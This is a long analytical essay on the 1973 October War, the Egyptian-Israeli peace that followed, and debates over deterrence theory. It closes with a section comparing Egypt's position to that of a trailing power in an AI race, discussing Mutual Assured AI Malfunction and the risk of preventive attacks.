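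Egypt and Israel still had to settle the terms after the visit. Carter brought Begin and Sadat to his retreat at Camp David in September 1978 and kept them there for thirteen days. They agreed on one framework for an Egyptian-Israeli treaty and another for Palestinian self-government in the West Bank and Gaza. Egypt and Israel signed the treaty in March 1979.

| Stage | What Egypt got | What Egypt gave |
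|---|---|---|
| November 1973 | Food, water and medicine for Suez City and the Third Army | Israeli prisoners, an eased blockade, and its demand for an immediate return to the 22 October lines |
| January 1974 | Both banks of the canal | Most of its forces on the east bank, and its demand for a prior promise of full withdrawal |
| September 1975 | Israeli withdrawal from the passes, and the Abu Rudeis oil wells | A promise not to use force, and passage for Israeli cargoes |
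| March 1979 | The rest of the Sinai, by April 1982 | Full peace and diplomatic relations before Israel had finished leaving, and tight limits on Egyptian forces in most of the peninsula |

Egypt won the Sinai but not the Gaza Strip or a settlement for the Palestinian refugees, which it had also demanded in February 1971. It also conceded more than Sadat had intended in 1971. His adviser Usamah al-Baz told Stein that by peace Sadat had meant an end to hostilities, an open canal and an end to the Arab boycott. In 1979 Sadat accepted an Israeli embassy in Cairo.

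### Did the war change minds?

If the war worked as Sadat planned, the fighting should have led people who had resisted an Israeli withdrawal before October 1973 to accept one soon afterwards. The Americans fit this description well. Kissinger had put off dealing with the Middle East for years, but after the war he went there eleven times in about eighteen months. Quandt, who worked for him, wrote that the crisis had shown the status quo to be "volatile and dangerous". Kissinger had already been planning an initiative for January 1974, but it is hard to imagine Meir letting Egyptian troops settle on the east bank of the Suez Canal that month if they had not already been there.

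Israel's conduct is weaker evidence that the war brought about the peace. Meir's government gave up the canal within three months, partly because holding the far side was expensive. But Rabin's government argued over the Sinai passes for more than a year, agreed to withdraw only after Washington offered enough in return, and went on building the settlement of Yamit. No Israeli government publicly offered to return the whole peninsula until Sadat had been to Jerusalem, four years after the war. Ofer Israeli concludes that the war "led directly" to Camp David. His evidence is good for the years up to 1975, but "directly" is too strong for an agreement that came after Israel and the United States had both changed leaders.

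### Or was it the choices made later?

Syria is the best test of whether the treaty depended on the people who signed it. Assad fought the same war and signed his own disengagement agreement in May 1974, but he did not make peace. The agreement limited each army to 6,000 men and 75 tanks in the ten kilometres nearest the buffer zone, as JTA's *Limited Forces Accord Signed; UN Observer Unit Approved* reported. The comparison is imperfect because Assad had lost ground in the fighting and the Golan Heights overlook Israeli villages, whereas the Sinai is mostly empty desert. It still shows that a country could go through the war and the disengagement without reaching a treaty.

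Stein gives Sadat the most weight and doubts there would have been any agreement without him. Sadat's pre-war idea of peace supports this view. In 1973 he meant to offer only an end to hostilities, so he cannot have been carrying out a plan for full relations. Begin also gave up every Israeli settlement in the Sinai, which Labor might not have done. Many historians think he did so partly to strengthen his hold on the West Bank. Carter deserves credit for Camp David, though Sadat had gone to Jerusalem to escape Carter's original plan.

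These choices did depend partly on the war. Sadat had told Kissinger that Egypt could not bargain while it was humiliated. An Egyptian president who flew to Jerusalem in 1972 would have looked as if he had come to surrender, and he might have lost office before he could sign an agreement.

### Or was Egypt lucky?

The case for luck depends on turning points that Egypt neither planned nor controlled, and Stein lists several. Sadat could not have known that Israel would trap the Third Army, that the superpowers would come close to a confrontation over it, or that Meir would want the Israeli prisoners back badly enough to let supplies through. Stein writes that Sadat turned the muddle to his advantage by "luck, cleverness, or a combination of both".

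Kissinger's help was partly predictable. Sheehan describes him deciding in the first days of the war that neither side should win decisively, because a draw would let him manage the peace. Indyk told The Washington Institute that Kissinger wanted a limited Israeli victory. Either aim gave him good reason to prevent an Egyptian collapse, and Sadat had counted on help of this kind. But Sadat was lucky in the timing, because Egypt's Third Army might have been lost if Kissinger had pressed Israel a week or two later.

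Sadat had not planned for the encirclement or its effects, but it helped the diplomacy. It made Egypt depend on Washington, led Egyptian and Israeli officers to negotiate directly, and gave Israel a burdensome position that it was glad to trade away.

Gawrych fairly credits the peace to the shock of the war, Sadat's statesmanship and American mediation, but these mattered at different times. The fighting brought in the Americans and led Israel to withdraw from the canal. For the treaty, Sadat later had to decide to offer Israel more than he had been willing to offer in 1973, and an Israeli leader had to be willing to give up the whole Sinai in return.

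### What the war cost

Ofer Israeli cites estimates that 2,687 Israeli soldiers and 15,000 to 16,000 Arabs were killed. The Arab figure is nearly twice Burr's. Meek puts the number of Israeli wounded at 7,500. The war cost Israel about $7 billion, as much as its economy produced in a year.

Syria fared badly. The agreement of May 1974 returned the land it had lost in the war and the ruined town of Quneitra, but Israel kept most of the Golan and extended Israeli law to it in 1981. By then Egypt had left the conflict, so Syria could no longer threaten Israel with a war on two fronts. Assad had refused to attend the Geneva conference because he believed it was cover for a deal that Egypt and Israel had already made, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Syrian President al-Assad and U.S. Secretary of State*.

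The Palestinians were not at Geneva either. Israel refused to negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), and Kissinger conceded this at once. Sheehan calls it a lost opportunity, because the PLO had just shown signs of accepting partition, though he admits that an invitation might have split the organisation. Stein suspects that Sadat was content with the PLO's absence. In 1974 Sadat endorsed the PLO as the only legitimate representative of the Palestinians, and Stein thinks he knew that Israel would therefore refuse to discuss the West Bank and would concentrate on the Sinai. Stein is guessing at Sadat's motives, but negotiations did stay on the Sinai. The Palestinian self-government promised at Camp David never came into being.

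Most Arab governments broke off relations with Egypt over the treaty. The Arab League suspended Egypt's membership in 1979, moved its headquarters from Cairo to Tunis, and did not readmit Egypt for ten years. On 6 October 1981 Islamist soldiers shot Sadat dead at a parade marking the anniversary of the canal crossing. They hated the treaty, but they also wanted an Islamic state, and he had arrested more than a thousand of his opponents the month before.

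Even so, Egypt has the Sinai and has not fought Israel since the 1973 war. The Cairo Review points out that no other Arab state has fought a full-scale war against Israel since then either, apart from a brief clash with Syria in 1982. Armed groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas have fought Israel instead.

### Judging the decision by its result

Ofer Israeli writes that history has "fully vindicated" Sadat's analysis. A good outcome is some evidence of a good decision, but less than it seems. Suppose that an observer in October 1973 thought it equally likely that Sadat's plan was sound, with a 60 per cent chance of success, or reckless, with a 20 per cent chance. After learning that it had succeeded, the observer should put the probability that it was sound at

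(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

which leaves one chance in four that Sadat was reckless and got away with it. The numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would leave room for doubt.

If the Third Army had surrendered in the last week of October, Sadat would probably have lost power, and historians would now describe his plan as a gamble by a desperate man. It is fairer to judge him by what he could have known when he ordered the attack. He had good reason to believe that the United States would step in, but much less reason to believe that it would do so in time. He could not have foreseen that Menachem Begin, who led the Israeli opposition in October 1973 and wanted to keep the occupied land, would be the one to give back the Sinai.

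## What the case shows about deterrence

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether the October War counts against deterrence theory. Israel was the stronger side and had shown in 1969–70 that it would fight for the canal, yet Egypt attacked. Janice Gross Stein and Richard Ned Lebow consider this a plain failure of deterrence. Lieberman considers it largely a success. They rely on much the same Egyptian evidence, so they disagree partly about what happened and partly about what a success would look like. (Janice Stein is not the historian Kenneth Stein, who wrote about the peace negotiations.)

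### Need and opportunity

Classical deterrence theory assumes that the enemy is hostile and will attack if he sees an opening. The defender therefore tries to leave none by being strong and making believable threats. Lebow and Stein call this a theory of opportunity and propose a theory of need instead. In their view, most leaders who start wars are in trouble at home or abroad and can no longer bear to do nothing. The defender can keep making war more dangerous for them, but that does not relieve the pressure to act.

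Threats may even make war more likely. The United States embargoed oil to Japan in 1941 to restrain it, but the embargo led Japanese leaders to conclude that they had to fight before their fuel ran out.

Lebow and Stein base the argument on ten crises between 1898 and 1973. They also reviewed ninety years of international incidents and, as Lieberman reports, found only three successes of "extended immediate" deterrence, in which a state protects an ally from an attack that an enemy is already considering. That finding has little bearing on Israel, which was defending its own front line rather than an ally.

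Stein thinks the 1973 war damages deterrence theory more than the War of Attrition does. In 1969 Egypt misjudged how Israel would respond, so a defender of the theory can blame human error. In 1973 Egypt's leaders expected Israel to fight back hard and attacked anyway. Stein also notes that they hardly discussed how much Israel valued the Sinai and described their own stake as one of honour and survival. Sadat spoke of "to be or not to be", and Shazly wanted to "symbolize our refusal to remain defeated".

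Lebow and Stein are not quite consistent about what Egypt expected. Elsewhere they say the Egyptians assumed Israel would accept the loss of its canal positions as a fait accompli. Egypt's preparations contradict this, since its whole plan relied on Israeli tanks attacking the bridgeheads.

Lieberman has a good answer to Stein's two puzzles. Egypt had learned in the War of Attrition that Israel would fight for the Sinai, so it did not need to find out again. Egypt had also lost money and influence among the Arab states when it lost the Sinai, so the talk of humiliation was not merely symbolic.

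### Three years without an attack

Egypt's delay in attacking suggests that need alone does not drive leaders to war. On 30 December 1970 Sadat told his commanders to be ready to fight when the ceasefire expired in February, even if the Soviet Union sent no more weapons, but he then renewed the ceasefire. By January 1972 his "year of decision" had passed and students were rioting, and he still did not attack. His commanders told him that they lacked the equipment and feared Israeli bombing of Egyptian cities. In 1972 several of them opposed even a limited operation, and he had to dismiss them. Lieberman concludes that Israel's threat deterred Egypt throughout this period, and the repeated delays are his best evidence.

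Stein accepts that Egypt held back, but she calls its military inferiority "only a temporary deterrent". She thinks it was "only a matter of time" before planners under pressure found a way around Israel's strengths, given their ingenuity and the flexibility of modern weapons.

Lieberman replies that such plans are hard to think of, and dates Egypt's to a meeting on 6 June 1972. Ahmad Ismail, then head of intelligence, reported that Israel's air superiority remained decisive. Sadat asked what Egypt should do if politics forced it to fight before it could counter Israel's threat to the interior. In Lieberman's account, nobody had asked this before, and the question led the high command to an option between diplomacy and all-out war.

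Heikal, Sadat and Shazly had all proposed a limited attack between 1969 and 1971, so Lieberman is wrong to say that Egypt did not attack in autumn 1972 because nobody had yet conceived of a limited-aims strategy. That explanation also contradicts his earlier statement that the high command was afraid in 1972 to attempt even a crossing that stayed under the cover of its own missiles.

Correcting the date weakens one of his claims and strengthens another. The idea occurred to several Egyptians within about two years of the 1967 defeat, so it can't have required rare imagination. But if the generals knew of a limited plan and still refused to carry it out, Israel was deterring limited war as well as all-out war. Stein is right that Egypt found a way around Israel's strengths, but besides time, Egypt needed new missiles, a way through the sand wall, and a war minister who would follow orders.

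Lieberman also says that Egypt made its final decision to attack only after it received Scuds that could threaten Israeli cities. The Scuds probably made it easier to go through with the attack, but Sadat had ordered preparations ten months before they arrived.

### A worsening military balance

Stein argues that Sadat attacked in 1973 because he thought Egypt had reached the peak of its strength and would only fall further behind. She compares him to Japan's leaders in 1941, who thought their chances against the United States would never be as good again.

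Egypt's commanders had discussed Israel's continuing lead in air power more than a year before the war. At a meeting on 6 June 1972, Shazly said that Egypt could not wait for its air force to catch up. He argued that even if Moscow delivered every aircraft Egypt had asked for, Washington would keep Israel ahead of its Arab neighbours combined, and that Israel was quicker to put new aircraft into service. Two weeks later the director of military intelligence repeated an awkward question from a Soviet journalist, who had asked whether a permanent gap meant that Egypt would never fight.

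Egypt did not attack for another sixteen months. In July 1972 Sadat even weakened his forces by expelling the Soviet advisers, against his officers' advice. Lieberman infers that the worsening balance of forces made Egypt look for a different strategy, and that once it had one, the overall balance no longer mattered.

This counts against the simple version of Stein's claim, in which a leader attacks because he sees his chances getting worse. But the two accounts are closer than Lieberman suggests, because a trend that prompts a leader to look for a way to attack is still one of the causes of the attack.

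The Egyptians also disagreed about whether their army would grow stronger. Sadiq, the war minister, expected it to and wanted to wait. If he was right, Sadat's reasons for refusing were political and economic, not military. That would weaken Stein's comparison with Japan but support her larger argument about leaders under pressure.

### Diplomacy and reassurance

Stein also argues that Egypt held back as long as it saw some prospect of a settlement, and attacked once it lost hope of one. She and Lebow therefore advise defenders to combine threats with reassurance, meaning offers that give the other side a reason to wait.

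Lieberman points out that the hopeful period was also when Egypt had no workable plan for a war, so either could explain why it stayed quiet. He cites Sadat's remarks to his generals on 24 October 1972. Sadat told them he had made his canal proposal of February 1971 partly to gain time, because the ceasefire was about to expire and the army was not ready. He said he had also hoped to get Egyptian troops across the canal without a battle, so that they would already be on the east bank if fighting resumed. Sadat was trying to convince reluctant officers that he meant to fight, which gave him a motive to present a peace offer as a trick. Still, his remarks are a reason not to treat every diplomatic move as a sign that he preferred peace.

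The eleven months before the war are more informative, because Egypt was planning a limited attack while talking secretly to Kissinger. It attacked after the talks failed, which supports Stein's argument. But the army did not expect to be ready before the autumn, so Sadat would probably have waited until then even if he had been more hopeful.

Lieberman's other objection is that Israel did offer reassurance. In June 1971 it set out its terms for a partial withdrawal from the canal:

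- The ceasefire would have no time limit.
- Egyptian troops would stay west of the canal, and inspectors would check that they did.
- The agreement would have no connection with Egypt's other demands.
- Israel would withdraw further only in return for a peace treaty.

Dayan was willing to let up to 750 Egyptian soldiers cross the Suez Canal as a symbol of sovereignty. Lieberman argues that Israel would have given up the Sinai for full peace, and that diplomacy failed because Sadat would not offer it until 1977.

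He is right about Sadat, who was not offering normal relations before the war, but wrong about the Israeli government, at least by 1973, when Meir was insisting on keeping a large part of the Sinai. The 1971 terms would have given Egypt a working canal and its cities back, but committed it to an indefinite ceasefire with most of the Sinai in Israeli hands. That would have made the stalemate more comfortable for Egypt, but Sadat wanted to end it. Israel never offered him reassurance about the territory, so the case cannot show whether such reassurance would have worked.

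### Was a small war a success?

Lieberman's boldest claim is that the limits of Egypt's attack show how well deterrence worked. After giving up on rapid conquest and attrition, Egypt could aim only at a narrow strip of desert whose loss would not threaten Israel's existence. He borrows Rabin's test of whether deterrence had "deflected" the attacker to something less dangerous.

Egypt settled for less than the whole Sinai mainly because it feared Israeli aircraft and tanks. There is good evidence for this, since Sadiq and others had wanted a war for all of it.

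As a general argument, though, Lieberman's is very hard to refute. If Egypt had not attacked, that would have counted as a success for deterrence. Its attack for a small objective also counts as a success, at deterring a larger war. Only an all-out attack would count as a failure, and even then Lieberman could say that the defender's threat had not been credible, since he believes that leaders attack only when they see a weakness in it. Weaker states can seldom attempt more than a limited attack, so almost any war they start will seem to support him.

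To test his claim, an analyst would have to decide before the event which kinds of attack the defender's threat covered and how credible it was. The analyst would also need evidence that the attacker had wanted a bigger war and dropped it out of fear of the defender. The Egyptian case meets the second requirement fairly well. But Sadat also had a political reason to keep the war small. He wanted Washington to mediate, and it would hardly have helped an Egypt that seemed bent on destroying Israel.

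Alexander George and Richard Smoke, two earlier critics of deterrence theory, had suggested treating such outcomes as mixed. A defender may deter an enemy from the most dangerous options without stopping him from choosing a safer one. This describes October 1973 better than either "success" or "failure". Israel deterred Egypt from trying to conquer the Sinai but not from crossing the canal, which the Bar-Lev Line and the threat of heavy retaliation were meant to prevent. Although Lieberman counts the 1973 war as less dangerous, it killed between two and three times as many Israelis as the 1967 war.

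Egypt paused after its early gains because its plan called for no further advance and its missiles could not cover one, but it later attacked again. Syria tried to overrun the Golan Heights and lost. Lieberman therefore goes too far when he says that the two countries failed to exploit their early gains because they were in awe of Israel's reputation.

### Does a state have to fight to be believed?

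Lieberman concludes from the whole history of the Egyptian-Israeli rivalry that a state without nuclear weapons to rely on may have to fight wars to prevent later ones. He starts from the economist Robert Frank's principle that a signal is believable if it is too difficult to fake. A government that is bluffing can call up its reserves or order an air raid, but it is much less likely to accept a long war, as Israel did along the canal in 1969–70, over land it intends to trade away.

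Proving that an army is better takes even longer. The losing side tends to blame its own mistakes, correct them and try again, or it hopes that the next shipment of weapons will make the difference. Only repeated defeats convince it that the problem is more basic. Lieberman's later book, *Reconceptualizing Deterrence*, develops this into a theory of deterrence as a process in which the weaker side eventually learns this lesson.

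His own chronology is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger defeat produces more restraint. Israel's victory in 1956 was followed by eleven years without a war with Egypt, but after its much greater victory in 1967, Egypt began shelling within two and a half months. The obvious difference is that Israel gave back the Sinai after the first war and kept it after the second. A victory makes the loser expect heavier losses in another war, but it also gives the loser a new reason to fight if the winner keeps the land.

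The same difficulty affects the peace that followed 1973. Lieberman credits it to what Egypt had learned, but Egypt also got the Sinai back and so had little left to fight for. Syria is a better test because it never recovered the Golan Heights or signed a peace treaty, yet no Syrian government tried to retake the land by force in the fifty years after the 1974 disengagement agreement. That fits Lieberman's theory well, although Syria had also lost its Egyptian ally.

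Lieberman's later book also covers Israel's rivalry with Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon. Their border was mostly quiet after the war of 2006. On 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel, Hezbollah began firing across it in support of Hamas. It kept the fire limited at first, but the fighting grew into a full Israeli offensive in September 2024. Under Lieberman's theory, the seventeen years of quiet can count as a success for deterrence and the limited fire as a partial success. Lebow and Stein could equally say that deterrence lasted until Hezbollah's leaders felt they had to act.

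### The strategy an attacker has available

Egypt had more weapons than Israel throughout its years of restraint, which supports Mearsheimer's view that the attacker's strategy matters more than the number of weapons. Mearsheimer also disputes the idea that deterrence fails when weapons favour the offensive. The 1973 attack supports his view, because the weapons that finally made it possible were antitank and anti-aircraft missiles, which are mainly useful for defence.

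Mearsheimer's theory accounts less well for the attack itself. To explain why Sadat accepted the risks of a limited war, he has to rely on exceptional political pressure, which is Stein's explanation. The theory also concerns the battlefield, whereas Egypt's plan depended on foreign governments stopping the war. Lieberman describes the plan more accurately as a strategy that was political as well as military.

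The two sides of the dispute nearly agree in their more careful statements. Lebow accepts that most attacks combine need with opportunity, and Lieberman writes that attacks occur when weakness and opportunity coincide. This seems right for Egypt. Pressure explains why Sadat kept looking for a way to fight and replaced the generals who would not. It does not explain why he fought in 1973 rather than in 1971, when he was under much the same pressure but had no plan that his army would carry out.

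The practical advice still differs. If need matters more, Israel should have negotiated over the Sinai. If opportunity matters more, it should have bombed the missile sites in August 1970, or kept enough troops at the canal to defeat a crossing without the reserves. Either approach might have prevented the 1973 war. Israel did neither, because it was confident Egypt would see the attack as hopeless.

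### Other weaker states that started wars

Paul (1994), in *Asymmetric Conflicts*, compared Egypt with five other cases in which the weaker side attacked. Malin, reviewing the book, called such wars the most surprising kind. Paul assumes that leaders weigh costs and benefits, but that their decisions also depend on timing and on how they perceive their chances. He looks for four conditions:

- a strategy of limited aims or a fait accompli;
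- weapons that give the attacker an advantage for a short time;
- the support of a great power;
- a change in domestic politics that brings insecure or more warlike leaders to the fore.

He scored each condition from 0 to 10 for every case, and his conclusion singles out the strategy as being of major significance.

Egypt clearly met the condition about strategy. It also had a temporary advantage in weapons, since its missiles and its tanks at the canal would matter most before Israel's reserves arrived. Great-power support is less clear, because the Soviet Union armed Egypt but did not want the war. At home, Sadat was an insecure new president who had to remove his rivals and then a war minister. But the generals he removed did not oppose war itself, and some wanted a larger one than he did.

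| Attack | What the weaker side tried to do | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Japan on Russia, 1904 | Cripple the Russian fleet in the Far East and win control of Korea | Victory in 1905, in a peace brokered by the United States |
| Japan on the United States, 1941 | Cripple the Pacific fleet and seize South-East Asia before America could recover | Total defeat in 1945 |
| China on American-led forces in Korea, 1950 | Save North Korea and push the Americans back from the Chinese border | North Korea survived, and an armistice in 1953 left the front near where the war had begun |
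| Pakistan on India, 1965 | Start a revolt in Kashmir and seize part of it | A ceasefire within weeks, and a return to the old lines |
| Egypt on Israel, 1973 | Take a strip of the Sinai and restart diplomacy | Military reversal, then recovery of the Sinai by treaty |
| Argentina on Britain, 1982 | Seize the Falkland Islands and negotiate from possession | Britain retook the islands in ten weeks, and the junta lost power |

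Japan in 1904, China and Egypt each achieved all or most of their main aim. The other three attackers failed, and each had misjudged how the stronger side would respond. Japan hoped in 1941 that the Americans would lose the will to fight. Pakistan expected the fighting to stay in Kashmir, but India sent its army across the international border towards Lahore. Argentina did not expect Britain to send a fleet 13,000 kilometres. Egypt did not misjudge Israel in this way, which helps explain why it was better prepared for the first week.

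China's war also resembles Egypt's in that both leaders had limited aims until the fighting went well or an ally needed help. After China's early success, Mao ordered his armies past the old border to drive the Americans out of Korea, and they suffered terrible losses. Sadat made the same error on a smaller scale when he attacked on 14 October.

Outside powers mattered in the successes, but their involvement did not guarantee success. American mediation helped Japan end its war with Russia in 1905, when Japan was running out of money and men. In 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the war over Kashmir to stop, and it ended without any gain for Pakistan. Egypt had more to offer a mediator than Pakistan did, because the United States had a chance to win over a Soviet ally.

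The six attackers also differed in whether waiting would have worsened their position. In 1904 Japan faced a Russia that was completing a railway to bring troops to the Far East, in 1941 Japan was short of oil, and in 1965 Pakistan faced an India that was rebuilding its army. Argentina should have waited, because Britain was planning to cut its navy. Leaders can be wrong to believe that they must attack soon, and Sadiq thought Sadat was wrong about this too.

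### The weaker states that stayed quiet

Studies of this kind have a selection problem because they start from wars that happened. They leave out the weaker states that had a grievance, considered the odds and did not attack, which are the cases in which deterrence may have worked.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 200 weaker states have a serious quarrel with a stronger neighbour. Ten of them attack, and nine of those ten were under severe political pressure. A researcher who studies only the ten will conclude that pressure causes war. Whether he is right depends on the 190 that he has not studied:

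- If 171 of them were also under severe pressure, then 9 of 180 pressured states attacked, or 5 per cent, and 1 of 20 unpressured states attacked, which is also 5 per cent. Pressure made no difference.
- If only 81 of them were under severe pressure, then 9 of 90 pressured states attacked, or 10 per cent, against 1 of 110 unpressured states, or about 0.9 per cent. Pressure made an attack eleven times as likely.

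The ten wars look identical in both versions. Even in the second, nine out of ten states under severe pressure did not attack, so it would be badly wrong to claim that deterrence rarely works.

Critics such as Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected that Lebow and Stein had deliberately chosen cases in which deterrence failed. Lebow and Stein chose failures because these produce wars, memoirs and official inquiries, while successful deterrence may leave no trace. A government that was afraid to attack looks just like one that never meant to. They accepted that choosing failures made their explanations tentative, but they also doubted that anyone could draw up a complete list of successes. That doubt is a fair reply to researchers who claim to have measured how often deterrence works.

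Paul deals with part of the problem by scoring a second group of cases, in which leaders considered a war but did not start it. This still omits governments so thoroughly deterred that they never considered war.

Counting wars started by the weaker side also requires agreement on which side was weaker. Paul's introduction includes the First Balkan War of 1912 because Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece had a smaller combined force than Turkey. But by the usual estimates they had more men in the Balkans when the fighting began, because much of the Turkish army was in Asia. Egypt, conversely, had roughly ten times Israel's population and a larger army, so a statistical study that measured strength by numbers would classify October 1973 as an attack by the stronger side. The study would leave out the most important fact about the case, that both sides expected Israel to win.

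A list of wars leaves out cases where deterrence worked, such as Jordan's decision not to open a third front against Israel in October 1973. Jordan had also lost territory in 1967, so a theory based only on grievance would have predicted that it would attack. Israel was already fighting on two fronts, but King Hussein did not attack across his own border, though he sent an armoured brigade to help Syria. His army lacked anti-aircraft missile cover like Egypt's and would have been exposed to Israeli air attack.

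The times Egypt held back partly make up for the missing cases. Stein counts five occasions between 1969 and 1973 when Egypt's leaders seriously considered using force, and they did not use it every time. The country, the enemy and the lost territory were the same each time, which makes the occasions easier to compare. The comparison supports the view that Egypt needed both a reason to fight and a plan it believed in. It cannot show how often other states in Egypt's position would do the same.

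## What the case suggests about a trailing power in an AI race

Many people who work on AI expect it to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans at most mental tasks, and later superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some think the first country to get there could dominate all the others. The Metasophist's blog post *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that a trailing power is unlikely to act against the leader while it still can. According to the post, if one country gained a decisive lead, its challenger could do little, because the weaker party could not feasibly strike first.

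Israeli analysts thought Egypt was too weak to attack. The October War shows that weakness alone does not rule out an attack, but a country behind in AI may not have Egypt's reasons or opportunities to attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that a trailing power would act comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten sabotage against any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It has four steps:

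1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would use this power peacefully.
3. The likeliest route there is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. This could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one, or the developers could lose control of the result and endanger everyone.
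4. Rivals would therefore want to stop a recursion, and at present they could, because data centres are large and exposed, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for chips is fragile.

In 1973 Israel, the stronger side, tried to deter Egypt from attacking. Under MAIM, a trailing power instead threatens to attack in order to deter the leader from building something. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat will make attacks unnecessary. They want governments to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, agree on inspections, and set out responses that start mild and escalate.

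Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat may not deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival has sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Some invented numbers show when this is right. Let success be worth 100 to the leader and stopping be worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that sabotage works, and *C* the cost of sabotage beyond the loss of the project's benefits, such as wrecked equipment and wasted investment. Carrying on is then worth

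100(1 − *p*) − *pC*

If *C* is 0, the leader should carry on even when *p* is 0.9. If *p* is 0.9, the leader should stop once *C* exceeds about 11, but if *p* is only 0.5, it should stop only once *C* exceeds 100. The threat therefore works best when sabotage is almost certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because it can push that state towards less dangerous methods and force the state to spend money on protection.

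Critics also doubt that governments would know when to act. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether rivals could recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that vague warnings can still deter. They point out that no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly how it would respond.

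Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a standoff of this kind is stable only if each government can clearly see its rivals' projects and sabotage them. The projects' security would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign governments. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

Mazarr bluntly criticizes MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would also have to decide whether to go to war based on uncertain intelligence, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a government that announces it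 will attack at some unclear point also gives its rival a reason to hide its work.

### The preventive-attack framework

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when AGI would tempt a state into a preventive attack. The newsletter Import AI quotes their four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
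- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The risk is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first country's lead to last. Burdette and Demelash still think war is unlikely, but they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. The abstract of a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both findings.

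A leading power might also attack because it feared losing its lead. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at a Washington think tank, said American agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres, if China were about to reach AGI first. His comments come from a South China Morning Post report that ludditus reproduces in *Quick Luddite Notes*.

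Egypt fits this framework badly because Sadat was not trying to stop a shift in power. It fits the second and third variables better, since by 1973 it had a workable plan and Sadat was willing to accept the likely losses. A low estimate of the chance of preventive war therefore does not rule out a smaller attack meant to force negotiations.

### China's position in 2026

China is the obvious trailing power, but the size of the gap is uncertain. In 2025 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, thought the United States and China were probably only months apart. In late September 2026 an American model led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with 58 points, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its new model, ahead of other leading open models, as SiliconANGLE reported in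 *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The difference in points can't be converted into months, and Chinese companies may have better models that they haven't released.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. In August 2026 the chip designer Nvidia issued a sales forecast that assumed no data-centre revenue from China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). The forecast is weak evidence of how much computing power China has, because China also makes its own chips.

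China's leaders do not seem to think they are approaching a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr says that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

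These attitudes make an early attack unlikely, but they might not last. If the doubters are wrong, China could suddenly discover that it is much further behind than it thought.

Neither Hendrycks and Khoja nor Mazarr mentions the October War, and the comparison that follows does not come from any of these authors.

### A worsening status quo

Sadat found the stalemate intolerable, but what he wanted back was a fixed piece of land. A trailing AI power would be worried about a lead that could grow. Suppose that AI capability doubles every *T* months and that the follower is *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

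2^(*L*/*T*)

If capability doubles every year, a six-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If AI research sped up so much that capability doubled every month, the same lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of 64. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Wildeford and Delaney can think a gap of months is too small to be decisive, while Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion could make it decisive.

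People also disagree about what such a lead would be worth. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making weapons by a factor of ten. The leader might then be able to threaten its rivals' nuclear forces, and countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if the attacker had superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination.

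For a country only slightly behind in AI, waiting may be the best choice. It can learn from what the leader publishes, avoid the leader's failed experiments, and steal some of what the leader keeps secret. Egypt had no such easy way to catch up with Israel.

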